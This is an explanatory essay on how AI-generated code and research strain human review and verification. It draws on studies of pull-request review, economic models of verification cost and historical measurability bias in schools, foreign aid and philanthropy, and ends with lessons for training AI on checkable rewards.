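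The company, which the researchers don't name, sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Engineers could use commercial AI coding tools with no spending limit. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

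AI probably caused only part of this rise. The main estimate of its effect is 1.46 times, based on comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues in the same months. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

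### Twice as much code to review

Suppose a developer used to spend 8 hours a week reviewing colleagues' code. If everyone submits 2.09 times as many changes and each review takes as long as before, the developer now needs 8 × 2.09 = 16.7 hours. If the changes are also longer and reading time grows in proportion, the total is about 29 hours, which leaves little time for other work.

The company did find more reviewers, but not enough. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Software took over much of the rest:

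| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The later percentages are shares of a much larger total, because for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 at the end of the period. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

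The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approval without comment may mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing that needed comment, or that they barely looked at it. The company's records don't show which.

Review also took longer. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than the same developer's other changes of similar size in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of merged changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall times fell in 2026 mainly because more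 changes received no written human comments.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, but those written by AI were merged as often as the others. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

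This is weak evidence that less human review did no harm. A merge is a less reliable sign of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and a count of reverts misses security holes and code that will be hard to modify later. The study also ended less than a year after AI began writing most of the company's code, so slow-developing faults had little time to appear.

People also seem to be reviewing a smaller share of the code from at least some contributors to open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a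 few very prolific people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They found that AI raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by as much as 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%.

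The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different tools. The 180% is the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. The first two kinds of tool raised commits by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30% and is still much larger.

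Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, a single stage looks like this:

output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

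*A* is the code arriving from the previous stage, *H* is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output to no more than 1.26. Raising it much further would require people to put more effort into the later stages or AI to take those stages over.

Review is only one of these later stages. Developers also have to test and polish a product and find out whether anyone wants it. Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of results, without measuring reviewers' hours. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Faster code review would not have helped much in either case.

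### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They assign two costs to every task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

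cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. Companies automate a task when AI costs less than a person's wage, and check the result when checking costs less than a set budget. This gives four regimes:

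| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 5, and the company will spend up to $500 on a check. A bug fix whose results are clear after half an hour costs 100 × 0.5 / 5 = $10 to verify. A new database design whose faults appear after 20 hours costs $400 to verify, and a pricing plan whose results take 1,000 hours to appear costs $20,000. If AI can do all three jobs cheaply, the first two are in the safe zone, and the company has a reason to use the pricing plan unchecked.

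Suppose the expert retires, and the replacement has an experience level of 3 and earns the same wage. Checking the database design now costs $667, which is over the budget. The task has moved into the runaway risk zone even though the AI hasn't changed.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall in this way across the economy, because people gain it partly by doing routine work. A simplified version of their model gives the level at which experience settles:

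long-run experience = (routine work + deliberate practice) / rate at which experience fades

If AI takes over so much routine work that the top line halves, experience eventually halves too, and every check costs twice as much. They call this the "missing junior loop".

Economists often describe computers as skill-biased, meaning they raised the pay of educated workers relative to others. Catalini and colleagues also predict what they call measurability-biased technical change, in which AI pushes down pay for any work whose results someone can measure, no matter how much training the work takes. Pay would hold up for work that nobody can measure and for people who accept responsibility for what AI produces. A highly trained analyst whose forecasts are easy to score could then lose more than a mediator with little formal education.

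The theory's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. One is that growing computing power eventually makes every task cheap to automate, while people's capacity to check grows slowly if at all. This guarantees a widening gap between what can be automated cheaply and what people can check. Another is that automation reduces the routine work from which people learn. This is plausible, but the model includes no data-based estimate of how fast it happens or how much experience people would lose.

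The formula for verification also includes the expert's wage for the whole wait until the result is known. In the example, reading the pricing plan might take ten hours and cost $1,000, but the formula gives $20,000. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever approves a plan is responsible for it during that wait. This responsibility is a real cost, but it resembles an insurance premium more than a wage, and it need not double when the wait doubles.

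Their definition of human checking determines part of the answer. When a check becomes measurable, as when someone writes a test suite, they reclassify it from verification to execution. Human verification then includes only what nobody has managed to automate, so it would look scarce however much checking AI took over. The pattern at He and colleagues' company fits the prediction that people check a shrinking share of the work, but the study has no data on pay, so it can't test measurability-biased change.

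### Referees

Academic journals rely on referees, who read other researchers' papers and usually receive no pay for it. A researcher's fair share of this work depends on how much they submit:

reports owed = papers submitted × reports per paper / authors per paper

Someone who submits two papers a year, each with three authors and three referees, needs to write two referee reports a year to do their share. If AI lets everyone submit three times as many papers, that share rises to six reports, which at eight hours each would take 48 hours a year instead of 16. Tripling is a plausible case because scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others in Hao and colleagues' study, although AI may not have caused the whole difference.

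The work is also spread unevenly, because only specialists can judge a specialized paper. If each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts needed 40 hours of expert reading, one person working full time would need about 16 years to read them all. Formal proofs can remove much of that work, but someone still has to judge whether a result is new, important and readable.

An expert may also notice errors that automatic checks miss. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes how a physicist supervising an AI coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A referee who knew programming but not the physics would probably have accepted the tests as sufficient.

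Authors who produce papers with AI save themselves time but take up more of the referees' time. Journals could shift some of the work back to authors by asking for material that makes papers easier to check, such as a formal proof, or data and code that an agent can rerun. This would work well for mathematics and statistics. It would help less in history, where a referee given every document behind an interpretation would still have most of the checking to do.

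### Paid graders

AI developers pay experts to write grading criteria, mark answers and test automatic graders. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote about 185 criteria each and gave nearly 61,000 verdicts to test the model grader. If each verdict took two minutes and physicians earned $100 an hour (both figures are invented for illustration), the verdicts would have taken about 2,000 hours and cost about $200,000.

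A large AI company can easily afford that, but at the same speed and pay, marking all 5.3 million of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training attempts would take about 177,000 hours and cost nearly $18 million. Developers therefore use experts mostly to set the standard and have a program or model apply it, so the demand for graders depends much more on how often developers need a new standard than on how many answers their models produce.

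Catalini and colleagues argue that experts who correct a model's answers reduce future demand for their own work, because the corrections become data that developers can use to automate the same judgment. They call this the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might earn more for longer if they all refused, but an expert who refuses alone loses the fee while someone else takes the job. If the theory is right, graders in a field will earn good money at first and less as models learn what they know.

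Gunjal and colleagues' experiment with medical questions gives this some support, since rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by people. But the model worked from reference answers that someone had to supply. Medicine and law also keep changing, so knowing last year's drugs or statutes isn't enough to grade this year's answers. Tracking graders' hourly rates in one specialty over several years would be a good test of the prediction, especially if models improved much faster there than in another specialty with similar pay.

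### Can people remain good at checking?

In the short run, the bottlenecks should increase demand for people who can check AI's work. Demirer told Eastwood that companies could make teams smaller and move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software. It is less certain whether people can do this work well for decades.

Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as AI improves. If one change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 44 changes a month will see one about every four and a half months. After dozens of good changes in a row, the reviewer is tempted to approve the next one quickly. He and colleagues cite older warnings from automation research that people rely too heavily on a system when they can't keep up with what it does. The rise in silent approvals fits this, as do Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which unsure students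 who got no feedback usually accepted a model's answer even when it was wrong.

There is less evidence that people lose the skill itself. He and colleagues cite work on AI weakening developers' understanding of their own code, but they support the claim that long reliance on AI erodes the ability to evaluate and debug with a conceptual framework, which describes how this could happen without measuring it. They also cite a controlled experiment in which programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

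In a study of one company, managers increased their output more than anyone else, by about 86% after adopting AI. Many senior people were therefore doing more hands-on work than before, though directing an agent may not exercise the same skills as writing code. Researchers could test whether those skills fade by planting bugs in unfamiliar code and asking experienced reviewers to find them without AI, before and after a year of heavy AI use.

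There are more data on entry-level jobs. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, a figure from research that Catalini and colleagues cite. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

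Technology companies may also have hired too many people in earlier years, so a gap like this doesn't show that AI caused the decline. He and colleagues' results also give companies little reason to prefer senior staff. Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the harm that Catalini and colleagues describe would take a long time to appear. If it takes ten years to become a good senior reviewer, companies that stopped hiring beginners in 2025 would notice the shortage around 2035.

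Practice exercises could replace some of the lost experience. A law firm that no longer needs juniors to read contracts could give them old contracts with hidden problems and compare their findings with an expert's. Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such exercises far better than ordinary training. But they acknowledge that AI can learn to do any task that a simulation captures perfectly, so the exercises would work least well for the unusual cases where human experts are most needed.

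### Letting AI check AI

The most practical way to ease the shortage of checkers is to have AI do some of the checking. Suppose AI-written software has 100 faults and a human reviewer finds 80. An AI reviewer that finds 80% of the rest leaves only 4, but one with exactly the same blind spots as the human leaves all 20. Catalini and colleagues worry most about pairs of AI systems, because a model is likely to accept plausible mistakes made by a similar model. Catalini told Murray that this creates a false sense of confidence. Catalini and colleagues assume in their theory that the penalty for shared mistakes is large, but they don't measure it.

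Experience so far suggests that an AI checker is useful even when it is closely related to the AI that did the work. During the translation of Bun into Rust, copies of Claude found many faults in each other's work, although at least 19 mistakes got past both the reviewers and the tests. The company that He and colleagues describe relied on AI review for most changes without a visible drop in quality. Shared mistakes should also matter less if the checker has information that the author lacked, such as the result of running the program on a customer's data.

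AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which create work for people. The web searches in Farrow and colleagues' study flagged claims in more than half of the unaltered medical answers. If a doctor has to investigate every flag, the automatic check saves time only when the doctor can safely skip the unflagged answers.

Another reply is that people will keep these jobs because someone has to be responsible. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can sue a doctor or a hospital, but not a model. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their willingness to insure what their AI does, and to pay experts well for the judgment this requires. Liability can also increase what a company will spend on checking. If the company in the earlier example had to pay for damage from a bad database design, it might raise its budget from $500 to $1,000, and the $667 check would again be worth buying.

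But responsibility may keep only a few people employed. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a small number of large firms and check only samples, because nobody could read everything. An expert who signs off on hundreds of decisions a day takes the blame for all of them but has examined very few. The incentive to check is weakest where harm is slow, spread over many people or hard to trace to one decision. For example, a company whose chatbot gives poor career advice is unlikely ever to pay for the harm, so it has little financial reason to hire anyone to check the advice.

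## Foreign aid, philanthropy and school testing: earlier cases of favouring what can be measured

Measurability bias is the tendency to put more effort, money or trust into measurable results than their value warrants. It existed long before language models. Economists have studied it in workplaces and schools for decades, and aid officials and donors still argue about how much harm it does.

### A worker with two tasks

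The standard account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their main examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills tested.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between tested and untested skills, and pupils need both:

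value of the teaching = √(hours on tested skills × hours on untested skills)

An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If a bonus for test results persuades the teacher to spend eight hours on them and two on the rest, the value falls to √(8 × 2) = 4. If test results rise in proportion to the hours spent on them, they go from 5 to 8. A head teacher who looked only at the results would think the teaching had improved by 60%, although its value had fallen by 20%.

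The bonus might also persuade the teacher to work longer. Twelve hours split nine to three would give 5.2, slightly more than the original ten hours gave. Whether the bonus helps therefore depends on how much extra work it brings and how unevenly it leads the teacher to divide the hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case assumes that an hour of work is equally hard for the worker on either task. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. With a fixed wage, the worker is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible split. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is the best contract, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

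Most jobs are less extreme. Leaving out the cost of making a worker's pay uncertain, their formula for the best bonus amounts to:

best bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × unmeasured work lost for each unit of measured work gained)

Suppose a unit of tested skills is worth 10 and a unit of untested skills is worth 12. If each unit gained in tested skills reduces untested skills by half a unit, the best bonus is 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4. If it reduces them by a whole unit, the result is −2, and the school would do better with no bonus. But gains in tested skills can also make the others easier to teach. If each unit adds half a unit of untested skills, the best bonus rises to 16.

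Employers can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one worker should do the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weak incentives. For example, a school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking, if the two can be taught separately.

### American schools after 2002

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, tested the critics' prediction. It required annual tests in reading and mathematics and penalised schools that repeatedly missed their targets. The model is about an individual's pay rather than penalties on schools, but in both cases the incentives cover some subjects and leave out others.

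The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports on a survey of 349 school districts, which described how their elementary schools had changed the timetable since the law took effect:

| Subject | Districts reporting a change | Average change in those districts, minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58% gave it more time | +141 |
| Mathematics | 45% gave it more time | +89 |
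| Social studies | 36% gave it less time | −76 |
| Science | 28% gave it less time | −75 |
| Art and music | 16% gave it less time | −57 |
| Physical education | 9% gave it less time | −40 |

About 44% of all districts had added time for English or mathematics and cut time from something else. Their cuts averaged 145 minutes a week, about a third of the time the affected subjects had received.

The federal Education Department disputed the survey's finding that schools were cutting time for some subjects. According to Education Week (2007), it cited a study that found a quarter of elementary schools increased teaching time for all pupils between 2003–04 and 2004–05, and no more than 2% made sizeable cuts to art, music or physical education. But that study covered a single year, and the largest cuts in the survey were to social studies and science.

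District officials may also have blamed the law for changes that would have happened anyway. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, addressed this by comparing states where the law's penalties were new with states that had introduced similar penalties in the 1990s, where the law changed little. In the states where penalties were new, elementary teachers moved time from science and social studies to reading, as the two-task model predicts, while total time on the main academic subjects stayed about the same.

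### Did the pupils learn more?

Higher scores on a state's own test are weak evidence of learning. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that scores on tests with consequences rose faster than scores on tests without them. Teachers can produce this gap by concentrating on the topics tested most often, a concern Dee and Jacob (2011) discuss in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. A few teachers cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the state's basic skills test to improve her own rating.

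Researchers therefore prefer the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) applied the same comparison between states to NAEP scores and found that the law improved younger pupils' mathematics, particularly among disadvantaged children. The gain in fourth grade was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The result is fragile because it loses statistical significance without the 2003 scores, which came very early for the law to have had such a large effect.

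They found no evidence that reading improved, although English had gained the most teaching time. The ten-hour example assumed that extra hours at least raise the measured result, but here they may not have. This may be because reading depends on knowledge of the world, which children gain partly from the science and history lessons that schools had cut.

Defenders of the law argue instead that the tested subjects support the untested ones. Sandra Stotsky, an education professor, asked in Education Week (2007), "If you can't read, what can you do?" She added that nobody can do science without mathematics. Her argument is strongest for children who are far behind, because a pupil who can't read a history book gains little from more time with it.

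Measurement can also bring help to neglected schools. Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?*, describes a Utah elementary school with many poor pupils that was close to missing its target. The district responded with tutors, consultants and stronger administrators. Dee and colleagues found that No Child Left Behind (NCLB) also raised spending more broadly, by about $570 per pupil, mostly from state and local funds.

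The federal government began loosening the rules in 2011 and replaced the law in 2015. *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* (Donald, 2026) reports that reading and mathematics scores have been declining since 2013, after two decades of progress. The Center for Education Policy Research's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) lists the fading of test-based accountability as one of two possible triggers. Thomas Kane of Harvard, one of the researchers behind these findings, compares the change to "turning off the smoke alarm", but he told Schwartz that accountability's role in the decline is harder to establish than its role in the earlier gains.

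The timing fits Kane's explanation, but it also fits the spread of smartphones and social media. The explanation is weaker for reading, because if the law never raised reading scores, its end is not an obvious reason for them to fall. Trends in reading and mathematics also can't show whether children now learn more history or music than they did in 2007.

### Natsios and the least measurable aid

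In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under President George W. Bush, argues that the more transformational an aid programme is, the harder it is to measure. He criticises auditors, budget offices and congressional committees for demanding numbers from every programme, and calls this "Obsessive Measurement Disorder".

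Natsios divides aid into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and persuading governments to change their policies. A charity can vaccinate children and count them. Training a health ministry to run its own vaccinations takes years, depends on local politicians and may fail, but if it works the country no longer needs the charity. He gives several examples of valuable work without quick numbers:

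- USAID awarded 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s to people from developing countries' governments and civil society. Its officers considered this their most successful kind of programme, but by 2010 the number had fallen below 1,000 a year.
- It organized the conventions that wrote Afghanistan's constitution, with advisers from Australia and Kenya. Natsios asks how anyone would have scored the convention that wrote the American one.
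- For twenty years it paid more than 90% of the budget of the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's research centre, whose work on property rights for the poor started debates around the world.

American aid spending did shift in the way Natsios describes. Health programmes grew from about 6% of the aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Democracy and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% without Afghanistan and Iraq. But measurability is only one possible cause. Natsios points out that no lobby opposes fighting disease, while governance programmes threaten powerful people in recipient countries. The HIV epidemic also gave donors a good reason to spend more on health.

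Natsios's experience supports the idea that measurable work attracts less hostility. He directed USAID's disaster relief around 1990, when the agency's inspector general was attacking its long-term projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. The inspector general left relief alone, and Natsios later concluded that this was because relief was fast, visible and popular, and people could count its results. The Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) endorses his principle and says aid officers learn it quickly in the field, which makes it a widely shared impression among people whose own work is hard to measure.

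Natsios's best evidence is a study that USAID commissioned of its democracy programmes from 1985 to 2005. Researchers compared spending with two standard ratings of how democratic each country was. Democracy aid had a significant positive effect, some of which appeared only years later, and the researchers detected no effect from other kinds of aid. Donors may have chosen countries that were about to improve anyway, although the researchers tried to account for each country's usual trend.

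This study also weakens his principle, because it measured the programmes he calls hard to measure. The results were slow to appear, like those of the diet in the first section, but they were measurable. Similarly, USAID's staff warned Natsios in 2001 that a new network of clinics in Afghanistan would need six or seven years to show results, and by 2008 deaths among young children there had fallen by 26%. Auditors would have misjudged both programmes after a year, but could have judged them properly if they had waited longer.

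Other cases don't fit Natsios's ranking at all. Smallpox eradication was easy to count and had a permanent effect worldwide. Work on the Afghan constitution was ambitious and hard to measure, but little of it remained after the Taliban returned to power in 2021 and set the constitution aside. Natsios concedes that field studies of de Soto's ideas failed to find some of the effects de Soto had predicted. When a programme's results are hard to measure, its failure can go unnoticed as easily as its success.

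### The argument over randomized trials

From the 1990s, a group of economists tried to make aid more measurable by using randomized trials. In these trials, researchers choose by lot which people or villages receive a programme and then compare them with the rest. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the main objections in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). Chance can leave the two groups different in ways that matter, especially in a small trial. An average effect doesn't show whether some people gained and others lost. Most importantly, a trial shows what a programme did in one place, and predicting what it will do elsewhere requires knowing why it worked. In Kenya, for example, Tessa Bold and colleagues found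 that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did.

Natsios's complaint also applies to research. Lant Pritchett, a development economist, argues that if researchers and donors favour questions that suit randomised trials, they will perfect small programmes while neglecting the changes that matter most. Large falls in poverty, as in China and Vietnam, came mostly from national economic growth, and researchers cannot randomly assign trade policies to countries.

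Defenders can point to decisions that trials changed. Many aid experts once thought people would value mosquito nets more if they paid for them. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this in Kenya and found that even a price of 60 US cents deterred most pregnant women, and that women who got free nets were just as likely to use them as women who paid. Nets cost a few dollars and prevent many child deaths, so giving them away became one of the cheapest known ways to save lives. Trials have also helped end programmes. No Lean Season, which helped poor Bangladeshis travel to find seasonal work, did well in early trials, but a larger one found no benefit. The charity Evidence Action closed it in 2019, partly because of that result.

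Pritchett's strongest point is that growth matters more than any small programme, but donors may not know how to cause growth. A bed net that prevents a death is worth more than advice that a finance minister ignores. Trials can also measure more of governance than Natsios's examples suggest. Corruption had seemed a standard example of something nobody could measure until Benjamin Olken studied road building in Indonesian villages. He had engineers dig samples out of newly built roads and estimate what the materials should have cost, and found that the near-certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points.

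### GiveWell and hits-based giving

Philanthropists have tried both approaches. GiveWell, founded in 2007, recommends charities that have strong evidence they work and do a lot of good per dollar, such as those that distribute mosquito nets. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended a different method in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). Like a venture capitalist, he was willing to fund projects with more than a 90% chance of failing if a success would be large enough. His examples included philanthropic support for the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution in farming.

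Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on bed nets and save 200 lives, or on a research project with a 5% chance of saving 10,000. The project saves 500 lives on average, so it is the better choice if the 5% estimate is right. But if the real chance is 1%, it saves only 100 on average, and the donor will struggle to find out which figure is correct. If the donor funded twenty such projects, the probability that all of them would fail is 36% at the higher chance and 82% at the lower one. A long run of failures is therefore compatible with both good and bad judgment. Karnofsky's historical examples don't show how often such projects succeed either, because people remember the successes and forget most of the failures.

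The two organizations are now more alike than these descriptions suggest. In 2022 GiveWell removed deworming charities from its list of top charities because it was too uncertain about their effects, but it opened a fund for riskier grants. Open Philanthropy had long given large sums to GiveWell's recommended charities alongside its own riskier grants. In 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and began seeking more money from other donors. Keeping proven and speculative grants in separate funds resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to split a job, because speculative grants then don't have to match the evidence for mosquito nets to get funded.

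### What carries over to training AI

The bonus formula applies to model training if "unmeasured work lost" means the damage that training on checkable tasks does to other abilities. Yin and colleagues in effect estimated this damage in their transfer experiments, where training harmed or helped other abilities depending on what the model had already learned. Graders that developers never use for training, like the independent ones in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, are a close equivalent of NAEP.

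Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy, a fixed wage, doesn't work in RLVR. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, out of habit, pride or affection for the pupils, but a model that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing. The closest substitute is to weaken the incentive by training for less time or penalizing drift from the starting model more heavily. This protects what the model already does well but can't teach it to give better advice.

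People may favour one task over another because they are tired or want a bonus, whereas a model changes through training updates. Developers can therefore sometimes avoid a loss without giving up the gain, as Oh and colleagues did by adding personas to mathematics prompts. A single training prompt can sometimes cover two tasks at once, unlike an hour of teaching, which has to be divided between subjects. Christiano's warning about easily measured goals is most relevant where no such prompt exists and the measured goal conflicts with the real one.

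A grant-maker can fund a promising historian or constitutional lawyer on judgment alone, without ever measuring the results, whereas RLVR needs a check to run. But a laboratory can use the same kind of judgment before training starts, when it chooses which tasks to train and how much to spend on graders, examples and human feedback for the rest. It can also pay someone to find a measure where none existed, as Olken did with his road samples. For career advice, that might mean following several thousand people for two years after they asked a chatbot whether to change jobs. The results would arrive too late to reward the model that gave the advice, but they could show which quick grading methods had given high scores to advice that people later regretted.
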